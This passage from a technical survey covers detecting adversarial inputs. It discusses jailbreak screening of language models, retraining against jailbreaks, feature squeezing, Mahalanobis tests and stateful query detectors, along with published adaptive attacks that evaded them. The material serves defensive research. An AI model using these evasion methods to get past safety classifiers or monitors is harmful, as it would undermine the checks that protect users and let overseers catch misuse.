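Google and Anthropic measured different things, so these miss rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's results, though they look far worse. Google counted individual harmful requests that a probe failed to flag, while Anthropic's testers had to find a strategy that worked on most of a list of questions and drew detailed answers. The two companies also tested requests in different fields, and each reported figures for systems it had built itself.

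### Attacks outside the training data

A detector trained on known attacks learns whatever features best separate them from ordinary inputs, but an attacker need not produce inputs with those features. In Grosse and colleagues' experiments, a classifier whose extra class was trained only on the fast gradient method caught more than 99% of inputs from that method but only 9.6% from the attack that changes few pixels. A defender who tested only on the fast gradient method would have missed this weakness. Training on the second attack and testing on the first gave a detection rate of at least 77%.

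Detectors trained on more varied data do better, and the best evidence for this is the 95% figure that Anthropic reports on unfamiliar techniques. But Anthropic's researchers assembled that test set themselves, and people who kept looking found kinds of attack that the classifiers handled badly. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

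Defenders can accept that some new attacks will succeed and retrain the detector quickly once they appear. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with six jailbreaking strategies against three language models. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy, and a language model produced about 1,000 variations on each example, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers retrained an input-screening classifier on these variations and harmless prompts, and adjusted its threshold to keep refusals at about the original rate.

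Retraining cut the success rate of further attacks with the same strategies by 99.6% on average. It cut the success rate of altered versions of the strategies, which the defender had not seen, by 93.6%. Average attack success across both groups was 1.3% when the researchers used the full number of variations, compared with about 12% when they used none. Another method that took fewer resources, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules to filter out the attacks, also did well on familiar strategies but lost more of its effect on altered ones.

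The researchers prepared the altered attacks in advance, so the experiment does not show how well retraining works against attackers who study the new classifier and adapt. Peng and colleagues note that attackers who know the retraining method might find ways to exploit it.

Retraining also requires an example of the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, when there is time for slower checks or human review. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can examine the conversations, but an antivirus vendor often has no equivalent record because attackers can test on a private copy of the software. Someone has to check the new examples for poisoning before they go into the training set.

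Even a fast response comes after the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues therefore consider the approach better suited to cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs many exchanges to achieve anything serious. If a single missed input can cause severe damage, as one piece of ransomware can, retraining protects later targets but not the one already hit.

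## Tests for unusual inputs and their limits

Some detectors need no examples of attacks. The defender measures how the classifier responds to ordinary inputs and flags any input that produces a different response. This avoids the main weakness of trained detectors, which often miss attacks unlike those in their training data. However, the method works only if adversarial inputs are unusual in a way the detector measures, and an attacker who knows what it measures can try to make an input look ordinary.

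### Feature squeezing

Images contain more detail than a classifier needs, which lets attackers hide changes in them. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed removing some of that detail and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. An ordinary image should get nearly the same answer before and after, but removing detail from an adversarial image often disrupts the attacker's small change and so alters the answer.

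The researchers tried three ways of simplifying, or squeezing, an image. Reducing the colour depth gives each pixel fewer values, which for handwritten digits can be just black and white. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated odd pixels. Non-local smoothing averages a patch with similar patches elsewhere in the image.

The detector runs the classifier on both versions and compares the two lists of class probabilities. If $g_i(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $i$, and $x_s$ is the squeezed version of $x$, the score is

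$$s(x) = \sum_i |g_i(x) - g_i(x_s)|.$$

The score is 0 if the two lists are identical and 2 if the classifier is certain of a different class each time. The detector flags the input if the score is above a threshold.

Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 3 so that the classifier labels it an 8. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker raises one background pixel from 0.10 to 0.35, lowers one pixel in the pen stroke from 0.90 to 0.65, and makes similar changes elsewhere. The squeezer then rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. The two pixels become 0 and 1, as they would have in the original image, so rounding erases the attacker's changes to them.

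For the altered image, the classifier gives a probability of 0.05 to "3", 0.93 to "8" and 0.02 to all other digits together. After squeezing, it gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Treating the other digits as one class, the score is

$$|0.05 - 0.90| + |0.93 - 0.07| + |0.02 - 0.03| = 1.72.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the image. For an unaltered 3, the probabilities might change from 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The score would then be 0.02, and the detector would accept the image.

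Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only ordinary images, so that no more than 5% of them scored above it. This makes the detector easy to set up, but it has to run the classifier one extra time for each squeezer. Different squeezers work against different attacks, so the best detectors combined two or three and used the highest score.

The researchers tested these detectors on eleven attacks that took no account of the defence. The detector for digits caught 98% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary images. On CIFAR10, the collection of small photographs in the earlier experiments, the figures were 85% and 5%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they were 86% and 8%.

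The detectors for photographs did worst on the fast gradient method, one of the simplest attacks, catching 21% of successful attacks on CIFAR10 and 43% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspect that this method makes larger changes than their squeezers can remove. Trained detectors, by contrast, tend to catch it easily but miss subtler attacks.

Xu and colleagues also tested a stricter threshold on CIFAR10 to compare their method with another detector. At that threshold, their method caught 62% of successful attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.28%. That rate would still give the cloud service in the earlier example about 128,000 false alarms a day.

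Squeezing can work on other kinds of input. Xu and colleagues point to research on lowering the sampling rate of audio and on correcting the spelling of text before a classifier checks it for abuse. It is less clear what to squeeze in an Android app, since DREBIN's features are already 0 or 1 and can't be rounded. A squeezer could instead delete code that never runs, but it would probably miss the well-hidden code that Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted.

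### Distance from ordinary inputs

A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is unusual, because a neural network can classify an input with almost complete confidence even when it is unlike anything in the training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) instead compares the input's activations with those of the training examples. These activations come from the layer just before the output and form a list of numbers $f(x)$.

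For each class $c$, the defender computes the mean $\mu_c$ of these lists over the training examples. The defender also computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each number varies around the class means and how the numbers vary together. All classes share the same matrix. The Mahalanobis score of an input is

$$M(x) = \max_c \left[ -(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c) \right].$$

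The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance from an input to the nearest class mean, scaled by the covariance. It is near zero for inputs that resemble typical examples of some class and strongly negative for inputs that resemble none. The detector flags inputs that score below a threshold.

Scaling matters because some activations vary much more than others. Suppose two independent activations have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that differs from the nearest mean only in the first activation, by 3, gets a score of $-9/4 = -2.25$. An input that differs by 3 only in the second gets $-9/0.25 = -36$. Both inputs are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but ordinary inputs almost never differ from it by 3 in the second activation.

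The score models each class's activations as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such clouds would give class probabilities of the same form as the network's own output. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove that the activations are distributed this way.

The basic score needs no attack examples, but the version that Lee and colleagues tested on adversarial images does, because it combines scores from several layers and uses a sample of attacked images to learn how to weight them. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen ordinary image as more normal than a randomly chosen attacked one (50% for guessing).

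For one network trained on CIFAR10, this figure was between 92% and 99.9% on four attacks when the detector learned its weights from the same attack it was tested on. When it learned them from the fast gradient method alone, the figure fell from 92% to 78% on DeepFool, but only from 96% to 94% on an attack developed by Carlini and Wagner. On a network trained to read house numbers, the figure for DeepFool fell from 96% to 72%. This version therefore shares some of the weakness of trained detectors against attacks they have not learned from.

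The paper's introduction gives 95.8% as the share of attacks detected at a false-positive rate of 5%, but the results table lists the same figure as an area under the curve. That area covers every possible threshold, including those that would flag half of all ordinary inputs, so a detector can have a large area and still catch few attacks at the very low false-positive rates a busy service needs.

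Researchers still use the same distance for newer systems. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), for example, describes a Mahalanobis test for language-model prompts and reports that it works well on several types of jailbreak.

### Density tests and the case for rejecting an input

A density test estimates how common examples like the input are in the training data. One method, kernel density estimation, compares the input's activations with those of every training example in the predicted class and averages the similarities, with close examples counting far more than distant ones. It does not require each class to form a single bell-shaped cloud, but the defender has to keep the training examples or a sample of them.

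Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) combined density with the classifier's answer in *When Not to Classify*. An attacker who wants a 3 read as an 8 while keeping it recognisable to people changes it as little as possible. The researchers therefore expected the altered image to look too unusual for an 8 and too much like a 3. The classifier's probabilities would strongly favour "8", but the densities would not.

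A follow-up on detecting model theft, also called *When Not to Classify* (2018), sets out the basic test. The detector takes the class that the classifier chose and finds which of the other classes has the highest density at the input's activations. It then compares these two classes in two ways. Scaling the two densities to add up to 1 gives a pair of probabilities $P$, and scaling the classifier's two probabilities in the same way gives a pair $Q$. The detector flags the input if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of disagreement between probabilities, exceeds a threshold:

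$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i} > t.$$

Suppose the densities give "8" a probability of 0.2 and "3" a probability of 0.8, while the classifier gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The divergence is about 1.9. For a genuine 8 with the same classifier output, the densities might give 0.97 and 0.03, and the divergence would be about 0.005.

Miller and colleagues report that their full method, which uses several layers and more information about the classes, outperformed earlier detectors on digits and CIFAR10 under three attacks. They also argue more generally for rejecting attacked inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly.

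An attacked image can reach a classifier in two ways. An attacker may intercept an honest person's image and alter it on the way, in which case that person still wants the right answer. Or the attacker may supply the image, in which case nobody else needs to know what it shows. A biometric authentication system can refuse access when a pattern is too unusual. Miller and colleagues add that detecting an attack lets an operator block the attacker or ask a person to decide, even if the classifier would have given the right answer.

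Most security classifiers face the second case, since malware authors and phishers make their own files and pages. If a scanner blocks everything its detector flags, the two together act as a stricter classifier. The detector is then worth adding only if it stops more attacks than adjusting the scanner's threshold would at the same false-positive rate. A flag still gives the operator evidence of an attempt to mislead the classifier.

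### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of the results so far come from attackers who ignored the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one who did not know the detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its type but not its trained parameters.

Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than most of the original tests, and six of the ten detectors proved much less effective than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. When the attacker knew everything about them, five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. On CIFAR10, Carlini and Wagner could fool the classifier and evade all ten detectors with changes too small for people to see. Detectors that used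 a second neural network did worst.

Some of the detectors relied on quirks of the data. One used principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies, ranked from most variation to least. Adversarial digits differed clearly from ordinary ones in the lowest-ranked components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank margin around each digit, where ordinary pixels are almost always exactly zero and typical attacks leave slightly higher values. They found no such difference on CIFAR10, whose photographs have no blank margin.

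A kernel density test did well on images of digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know could evade it, but only by making changes nearly twice as large, which people might begin to notice. On CIFAR10, the test failed even against an attacker who was unaware of it. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original, so it looked more ordinary by this measure.

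The most successful detector ran the classifier repeatedly, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and flagged inputs for which the outputs varied too much. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs per input, which would take a lot of computation on a large service. The detector caught 75% of attacks on digits and 95% on CIFAR10 when the attacker was unaware of it. It still caught 60% of attacks when Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it with full knowledge of how it worked, but their second attempt succeeded 98% of the time.

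One detector would have looked fairly robust if testing had stopped after the first attempt. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" describes it as the only one of the ten detectors tested that was not completely broken, because the attacker had to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR10. People still could not see these changes.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret did not help much. The attack on the kernel density test worked equally well when the attacker had only 5% of the training data and the defender had used none of that portion. For the detector with random switching, the researchers prepared attacks on digits using a substitute, and 90% of them also fooled the target. Making the changes 15% larger raised this to 98%.

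*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that attackers who knew about feature squeezing, which was not among the ten, could defeat both the individual squeezers and the combined detector with small changes to the input. It also found that a combination of several weak detectors was not much harder to fool than the separate detectors.

Xu and colleagues then ran that attack on their own detector for digits, which had a much lower threshold than the one in the original test. The attack succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong digit counted as success, compared with 100% in the original test, and less often when the attacker needed a particular digit. Many of the altered images looked obviously suspicious. When the researchers capped the change to each pixel at 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% or less. But they applied the cap by trimming the changes after the attack had finished, and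 an attacker who planned for the cap from the start might do better.

They also varied the squeezer's cut-off between black and white at random to make it unpredictable. The attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17%, then rose to about 47% when the attacker allowed for the randomness, though with larger and more noticeable changes to the images. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that existing attacks with stronger settings could easily get past the combined detector while barely changing how the image looked.

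Researchers responded to failures like these by testing their own defences against adaptive attackers. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences, including several detectors, from three leading machine-learning conferences to represent different ideas. They did not base the selection on the results, and they reported on every defence they chose.

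They circumvented all thirteen defences. Most of the defences gave no extra robustness, as the attacks reduced accuracy to the level of an undefended model. The attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried, but each had to be tailored to its defence. The researchers sent their findings to the designers beforehand, and all but one team, which did not reply, agreed that the attacks worked.

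Tramèr and colleagues found that a designer's failure to break a defence poorly predicted whether someone else could break it, even when the designer had tried to think like an attacker. They do not conclude that the underlying ideas are worthless, since some version of them might still improve robustness. Designers claimed that all thirteen defences could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, so the failures are weaker evidence about attackers who know only part of the system.

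### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection has a limited advantage over classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Anyone with a detector robust to changes of size $\varepsilon$ can use it to build a classifier robust to changes of size $\varepsilon/2$, though the classifier may be far too slow to use.

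The proof starts with a classifier that can abstain, meaning that it either returns a class or rejects the input. Take an ordinary input $x$. The classifier is robust at $x$ if it meets two conditions:

1. It accepts $x$ itself and gives the correct class.
2. For every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, it either gives the correct class or abstains.

Without the first condition, a system that rejected everything would count as perfectly robust.

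The original system can be converted into a new classifier that never abstains. The new classifier receives an input $x'$, which an attacker may have moved by up to $\varepsilon/2$ from $x$. If the original system accepts $x'$, the new classifier returns the same class, which is correct because $x'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the original system rejects $x'$, the new classifier searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that the original system accepts, and returns the class of that input.

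This search always finds something. The clean input $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$, and the original system accepts it. The new classifier doesn't know which point is $x$, and may well find some other accepted point $u$, but this doesn't matter. By the triangle inequality, going from $x$ to $u$ directly cannot be longer than going through $x'$:

$$d(x, u) \le d(x, x') + d(x', u) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

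So $u$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and the original system is either correct or abstains on every input within that distance. It did not abstain on $u$, so the class it gave is correct, and the new classifier returns that class.

The argument applies to each ordinary input separately, so if the original system is robust for 75% of inputs, the new classifier is robust for at least those inputs. Its accuracy on unaltered inputs is also at least as high, since it gives the same answer whenever the original system accepts.

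A one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. Suppose the clean input is at 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 8. If the attacker moves the input to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, which includes the clean input, and every accepted point in that range is classified correctly. If the attacker moves the input to 6, a search of the same width covers 2 to 10, which excludes the clean input. The guarantee does not cover points beyond 8, so the search could return the wrong class.

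Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which have the same property. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one. If 000 arrives as 011, the receiver can detect the error but would wrongly correct the message to 111, the nearest valid one.

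Tramèr also proves the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust to changes of $\varepsilon/2$, a defender can build a detector that is robust to changes of $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently classified point within $\varepsilon/2$. The detector also rejects ordinary inputs near a boundary, so it may be less accurate on unaltered inputs than the original classifier.

### Why the search is too slow to use

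The classifier in the proof has to search more inputs than any computer could check. A CIFAR10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. If the search may change each value by up to 4 in either direction, there are nine options per value and about $10^{2931}$ possible images.

A defender could use a faster, gradient-based search, but neural networks have complicated decision boundaries, and the search could miss every accepted point. The proof would then no longer apply. The theorem therefore does not give defenders a practical way to turn a good detector into a good classifier. It also does not rule out a fast, robust detector for a task where every equally robust classifier is slow.

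Tramèr argues that the classifier would be remarkable despite being slow. Nobody knows how to make image classifiers much more robust by spending more computation on each input, and the evidence suggests that the main limit is the amount of training data. The construction uses the detector unchanged, so it needs no extra data. A claim to detect attacks of size $\varepsilon$ should therefore be as surprising as a claim to classify correctly under attacks of size $\varepsilon/2$.

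### What fourteen detectors had claimed

Researchers have studied robust classification for longer and more carefully than robust detection, so Tramèr could use the best classification results to check the claims of 14 published detectors. To calculate the accuracy each claim implied, he subtracted three published error rates from 100%: the share of attacks the detector missed, the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly flagged, and the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs. This can count the same failure twice, so it tends to understate what the designers claimed.

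A detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had error rates of 19%, 20% and 5% on CIFAR10, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% against changes half as large. The Mahalanobis detector's results imply a robust accuracy of at least 81%, compared with 59% for the best classifier he knew of. The results for feature squeezing on ImageNet imply at least 67%, compared with 54%.

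Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time, although none of their designers had claimed such an advance. Of the other two, one implied a robust accuracy of at least 66%, where the best classifier reached 79%, and the other implied at least 30%, where the best reached 55%.

The twelve claims could still be true, but only if the detectors' designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr thinks it more likely that the detectors were weaker than they seemed, because most of the twelve had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and other researchers had already broken several of them. Raghuram and colleagues had tried adaptive attacks, but their claim for digits covered changes larger than the average distance from an image of one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so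 an attacker could replace a 3 with an 8.

Claims with a mathematical guarantee fit the theorem much better. One certified classifier was provably right on 39% of CIFAR10 images under changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, while a certified detector had a guarantee for 37% under changes of up to 8/255. This agrees with the theorem's prediction that allowing a system to abstain roughly doubles the size of change it can withstand.

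### What the theorem leaves open

The proof requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and many realistic attacks have no such measure. An adversarial patch, for example, is a small area of an image that the attacker can change completely, like a sticker on a sign. Researchers usually measure its size by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Two patches in opposite corners can each be small, but a single patch covering both would have to span most of the image. The size of the combined change can therefore be much larger than the two separate sizes added together, which breaks the step in the proof that adds two distances.

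Malware raises a similar difficulty, because a distance has to be the same in both directions, but adding code to an app is much safer than removing it. The theorem therefore reveals little about how hard it is to detect altered malware, though this is no reason to think it is easy.

The theorem also concerns worst cases. A single misclassified, undetected point within distance $\varepsilon$ counts as a failure, even if no real attacker would find it. A detector that fails this standard may still stop attackers who have limited knowledge, time or skill, and the phishing evidence suggests that many attackers use simple methods. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines nine defences to see whether those that fail against attackers with full knowledge still work against adaptive attackers who can't access the model's internals. Carlini and Wagner's results give some reason for caution, since their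 attacks worked nearly as well without the detector's parameters.

Finally, the proof covers only detectors that examine a single input in isolation. A real service may also have information about which account sent a file, whether a face image came from a genuine camera, and what the same sender submitted earlier. A detector that uses this information can treat two identical inputs differently.

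Earlier submissions are especially useful for detecting an attacker who has to experiment, because a detector can also flag failed attempts. On CIFAR10, feature squeezing flagged 22% of adversarial images that had failed to fool the classifier, compared with 5% of ordinary images. If each result were independent, ten failed attempts would have a 92% chance of raising at least one alarm, but ten ordinary images would have a 40% chance, so a single alarm would not be enough to identify an attacker.

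## Recognising an attack from a series of queries

A stateful detector stores earlier inputs and compares each new one with them. It can therefore detect an attacker's search for an adversarial input, rather than judging only the finished input. An alarm raised before the search ends can stop the attack. This works only against attackers who search by querying the live service, not those who use a private copy or a substitute model.

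### Why a search produces similar inputs

An attacker who sees only scores can still estimate the gradient. Suppose $f(x)$ is the score of the class the attacker wants. The attacker picks $n$ random directions $\delta_i$, takes a small step $\sigma$ in each, and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x + \sigma\delta_i)\,\delta_i.$$

Directions that raise the score get more weight in the sum, so the result points roughly towards higher scores. The estimate is accurate near $x$ only if all the test points are near $x$, so the attacker has to send nearly identical inputs.

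If the service returns only a label, the attacker needs even more queries than when it returns a score. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, describe a well-known attack called NES, in which the attacker requests labels for random variations on each test point and uses the share labelled as the desired class in place of the score. With the default settings of four test points and 50 labels for each, a single step takes 200 queries.

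Other attacks, such as the boundary attack, do not estimate a gradient. The attacker starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it gradually towards the image to be disguised, staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Successive queries are again very similar.

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet photographs. The attacks also took many queries, with medians ranging from 760 to about 70,000 where at least half the runs finished.

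### Distance to the nearest stored queries

Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a separate history for each account. A neural network, the encoder $E$, turns every image into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar lists to an image and a shifted, rotated or brightened copy, and dissimilar lists to different images. Comparing pixels directly would be less reliable, because moving a picture slightly changes many pixels, and it would require the service to store its customers' images.

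For each new query $x$, the detector finds the $k$ closest stored queries $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and averages their distances:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i) \rVert.$$

The detector flags the query if $d(x)$ is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues used $k = 50$ and set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order.

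After an alarm, the service cancels the account and clears its history, so the attacker has to open another account to continue. The researchers therefore measured the defence's success by how many accounts an attack used. Both standard attacks they tried eventually succeeded every time, but the boundary attack needed an average of 14,720 queries and 288 accounts, and NES needed 325,200 queries and 6,377 accounts. Both results amount to about one alarm every 51 queries, the fastest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

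The detector's designers then tried to evade it with query blinding, which disguises each query so that it looks less like the others but still gets a useful answer. Changing the images' brightness or contrast barely changed the alarm rate. A neural network trained to disguise the images did better, triggering one alarm about every 138 queries. With this network, the attack succeeded in 76% of attempts and used 97 accounts on average.

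Storing the encodings of a customer's queries costs little. A customer sending queries at the maximum rate Google's image service then allowed would send 10.8 million in 100 hours. Their encodings would take up 5.5 GB and cost about $0.14 a month to store.

The detector protects particular images, not the classifier as a whole. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who would accept any error could submit ordinary images until the classifier got one wrong. This would take about 13 attempts with a classifier that is 92% accurate.

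### The distribution of distances

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) addresses model theft, which is often a step towards evasion, by examining the distances between one client's queries. These distances roughly follow a normal distribution for ordinary inputs, but often do not for inputs that an attacker has generated to explore the model.

One attack starts with a few natural images and a substitute model trained on the service's answers. The attacker then makes a new query from each existing one by moving every pixel by 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the direction given by the substitute's gradient. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the new image is about $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ away from the old one, ignoring pixels already at the end of their range. The number of queries doubles each round, and many of the distances between them are close to 2.8.

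According to *D-ADD* (2025), a later work on model theft, PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic to measure how well the distances fit a bell curve:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}.$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ are the distances in increasing order, $\bar{d}$ is their mean, and $a_i$ are constants derived from the normal distribution. $W$ is close to 1 for a good fit and lower for a poor one.

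Juuti and colleagues report that PRADA detected every earlier model-theft attack with no false positives. But Chen and colleagues note that because PRADA checks only the shape of the distribution of distances between queries, an attacker can add dummy queries to restore the bell curve. *D-ADD* also finds PRADA unsuitable against three newer theft attacks, whose queries produce distances much like those of ordinary customers.

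### Fingerprints of an input

Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues developed, replaces distances with a search for exact matches between small pieces of images. It uses hashes. A hash function turns data into a number, always giving the same number for the same data, and nobody can practically work backwards from the number to the data. The detector processes each query in four steps:

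1. It divides the range of pixel values, 0 to 255, into bins of 50 and replaces each value with its bin number. This erases most small changes.
2. It lays the values out in a single row, slides a window of 20 or 50 values along the row one place at a time, and hashes the contents of each window.
3. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It flags the query if more than 25 of these hashes also appear in the fingerprint of any one earlier query.

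An image of ten pixels has the values 12, 60, 70, 130, 148, 210, 220, 90, 30 and 10. Their bin numbers are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 1, 0 and 0. An attacker sends a second version with the values 15, 57, 74, 128, 152, 207, 224, 88, 33 and 8. Every pixel has changed, but only the fifth has moved to a different bin, from 2 to 3. The table uses windows of three values and made-up two-digit hashes.

| Window | First image | Hash | Second image | Hash |
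|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 17 | 0, 1, 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 83 | 1, 1, 2 | 83 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 45 | 1, 2, 3 | 54 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 4 | 91 | 2, 3, 4 | 33 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 4 | 08 | 3, 4, 4 | 70 |
| 6 | 4, 4, 1 | 76 | 4, 4, 1 | 76 |
| 7 | 4, 1, 0 | 62 | 4, 1, 0 | 62 |
| 8 | 1, 0, 0 | 29 | 1, 0, 0 | 29 |

If a fingerprint consists of the four highest hashes, the first image's fingerprint is 91, 83, 76 and 62, and the second's is 83, 76, 70 and 62. They share three hashes, so a detector with a threshold of two flags the second image. An unrelated image would have few windows in common with the first and would probably share none of the four hashes.

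A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 windows of 20 values, and changing one value affects at most 20 of them. The defender also mixes a secret random value, called a salt, into every hash, so an attacker cannot work out which windows will be in the fingerprint.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, allowing five attacks up to 100,000 queries each. Blacklight detected every attack before it could succeed. For four of the attacks, the first alarm came after two to seven queries on average, and Blacklight flagged at least 95% of all the queries. The boundary attack took 19 to 48 queries to detect, and Blacklight flagged 62% to 95% of its queries. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded. The false-positive rate was below 0.1%.

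On CIFAR-10, the researchers also tested Chen and colleagues' detector, which flagged less than 2% of the attack queries. Attackers who continued despite the alarms succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time. The detector clears its history after each alarm and then needs 50 more queries, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2%. The low rate therefore does not mean that it failed to recognise the attack queries. The detector relies on banning accounts, and the comparison assumed that bans would not stop the attacker.

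A Blacklight fingerprint takes up 1,600 bytes. The cloud service in the earlier example would need 16 GB to store the fingerprints of a day's 10 million files, a small amount for a modern server. Searching 100,000 stored fingerprints takes a few milliseconds, and the time hardly grows as more are added. By contrast, comparing one ImageNet image directly with a million others took 23 minutes.

However, the false-positive rate may grow as more queries are stored, because each one is another chance for a coincidental match. Li and colleagues measured the rate on test sets of 10,000 to 50,000 images. If two unrelated inputs had a one in ten million chance of matching, an input compared with 10,000 others would match at least one of them 0.1% of the time, but an input compared with 10 million would do so about 63% of the time.

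### Attackers who spread their queries out

An attacker who knows about such a detector can try to make the queries less alike. Li and colleagues tested this against Blacklight by adding noise to the queries and by shifting, rotating and zooming the images. Strong noise made the attacks fail, and Blacklight detected every attack that still succeeded. They also considered an attacker who stops after each rejection and waits for the service to clear its database. The fastest attack needed 1,092 waits, or about three years if the service clears the database daily.

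Blacklight detected fewer attacks when the adversarial image could differ more from the original. With a perturbation budget four times as large, it detected only 40% of boundary attacks and 40% of attacks using a related method. Lowering the matching threshold from 25 hashes to 15 raised detection of the boundary attack to 95%, but it did not improve detection of the related method, and the false-positive rate rose to 0.74%. Weaker detection at larger budgets is a concern for malware detection, where the attacker has no fixed budget.

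In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues showed that attackers who adapted to such detectors could raise their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%.

A defender could respond by counting less similar queries as matches, but this causes more false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analysed this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. In their simplest model, the detector rounds each input to the nearest whole number and flags it if an earlier input rounded to the same number. Ordinary inputs cluster around different whole numbers, and a false positive occurs when one rounds to a neighbouring cluster's number. The attacker adds random noise to an ordinary input, hoping the result will round to a different number.

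With a single input value, the detection rate cannot exceed

$$1 - P(|\text{noise}| > 0.5) \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate}).$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, it exceeds 0.5 in either direction about 32% of the time. The detector can then catch at most 68% of attack queries with no false positives, or 71% with a false-positive rate of 10%. If the attacker doubles the noise, the limit with no false positives falls to 38%.

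Hooda and colleagues prove a similar limit for a broader class of detectors. The limit is higher when ordinary inputs are further apart, because they are then easier to distinguish from variations on one input. The researchers also tested Blacklight and PIHA, another hash-based detector, on a million images from each of two collections. Every increase in detection brought more false positives, and larger noise made the trade-off worse.

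Spreading queries out also makes the attack less effective, because distant test points give a poorer estimate of the gradient. When Chen and colleagues' simulated attacker made larger changes to the brightness, its success rate fell from 55% to 43% and the average successful attack took 24,500 queries instead of 13,500.

### Innocent queries that look alike

Ordinary customers also send similar inputs. A fixed camera produces long runs of nearly identical frames, a person may retry a face check several times within a minute, and a software company may submit successive builds of the same program. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, ran Blacklight with its default settings on harmless sequences of 50 camera stills. Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences in one set of tests and 96 of 100 in the other.

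Their own detector uses similarity only to select sequences of queries for a second test. In the first phase, it hashes windows of the image, much as Blacklight does. However, it uses wider bins, rounds some values up at random and chooses the windows at random. The randomness makes it harder for an attacker to find the smallest change that escapes detection. The first phase's threshold can be low, as in Anthropic's two-stage screening of language models.

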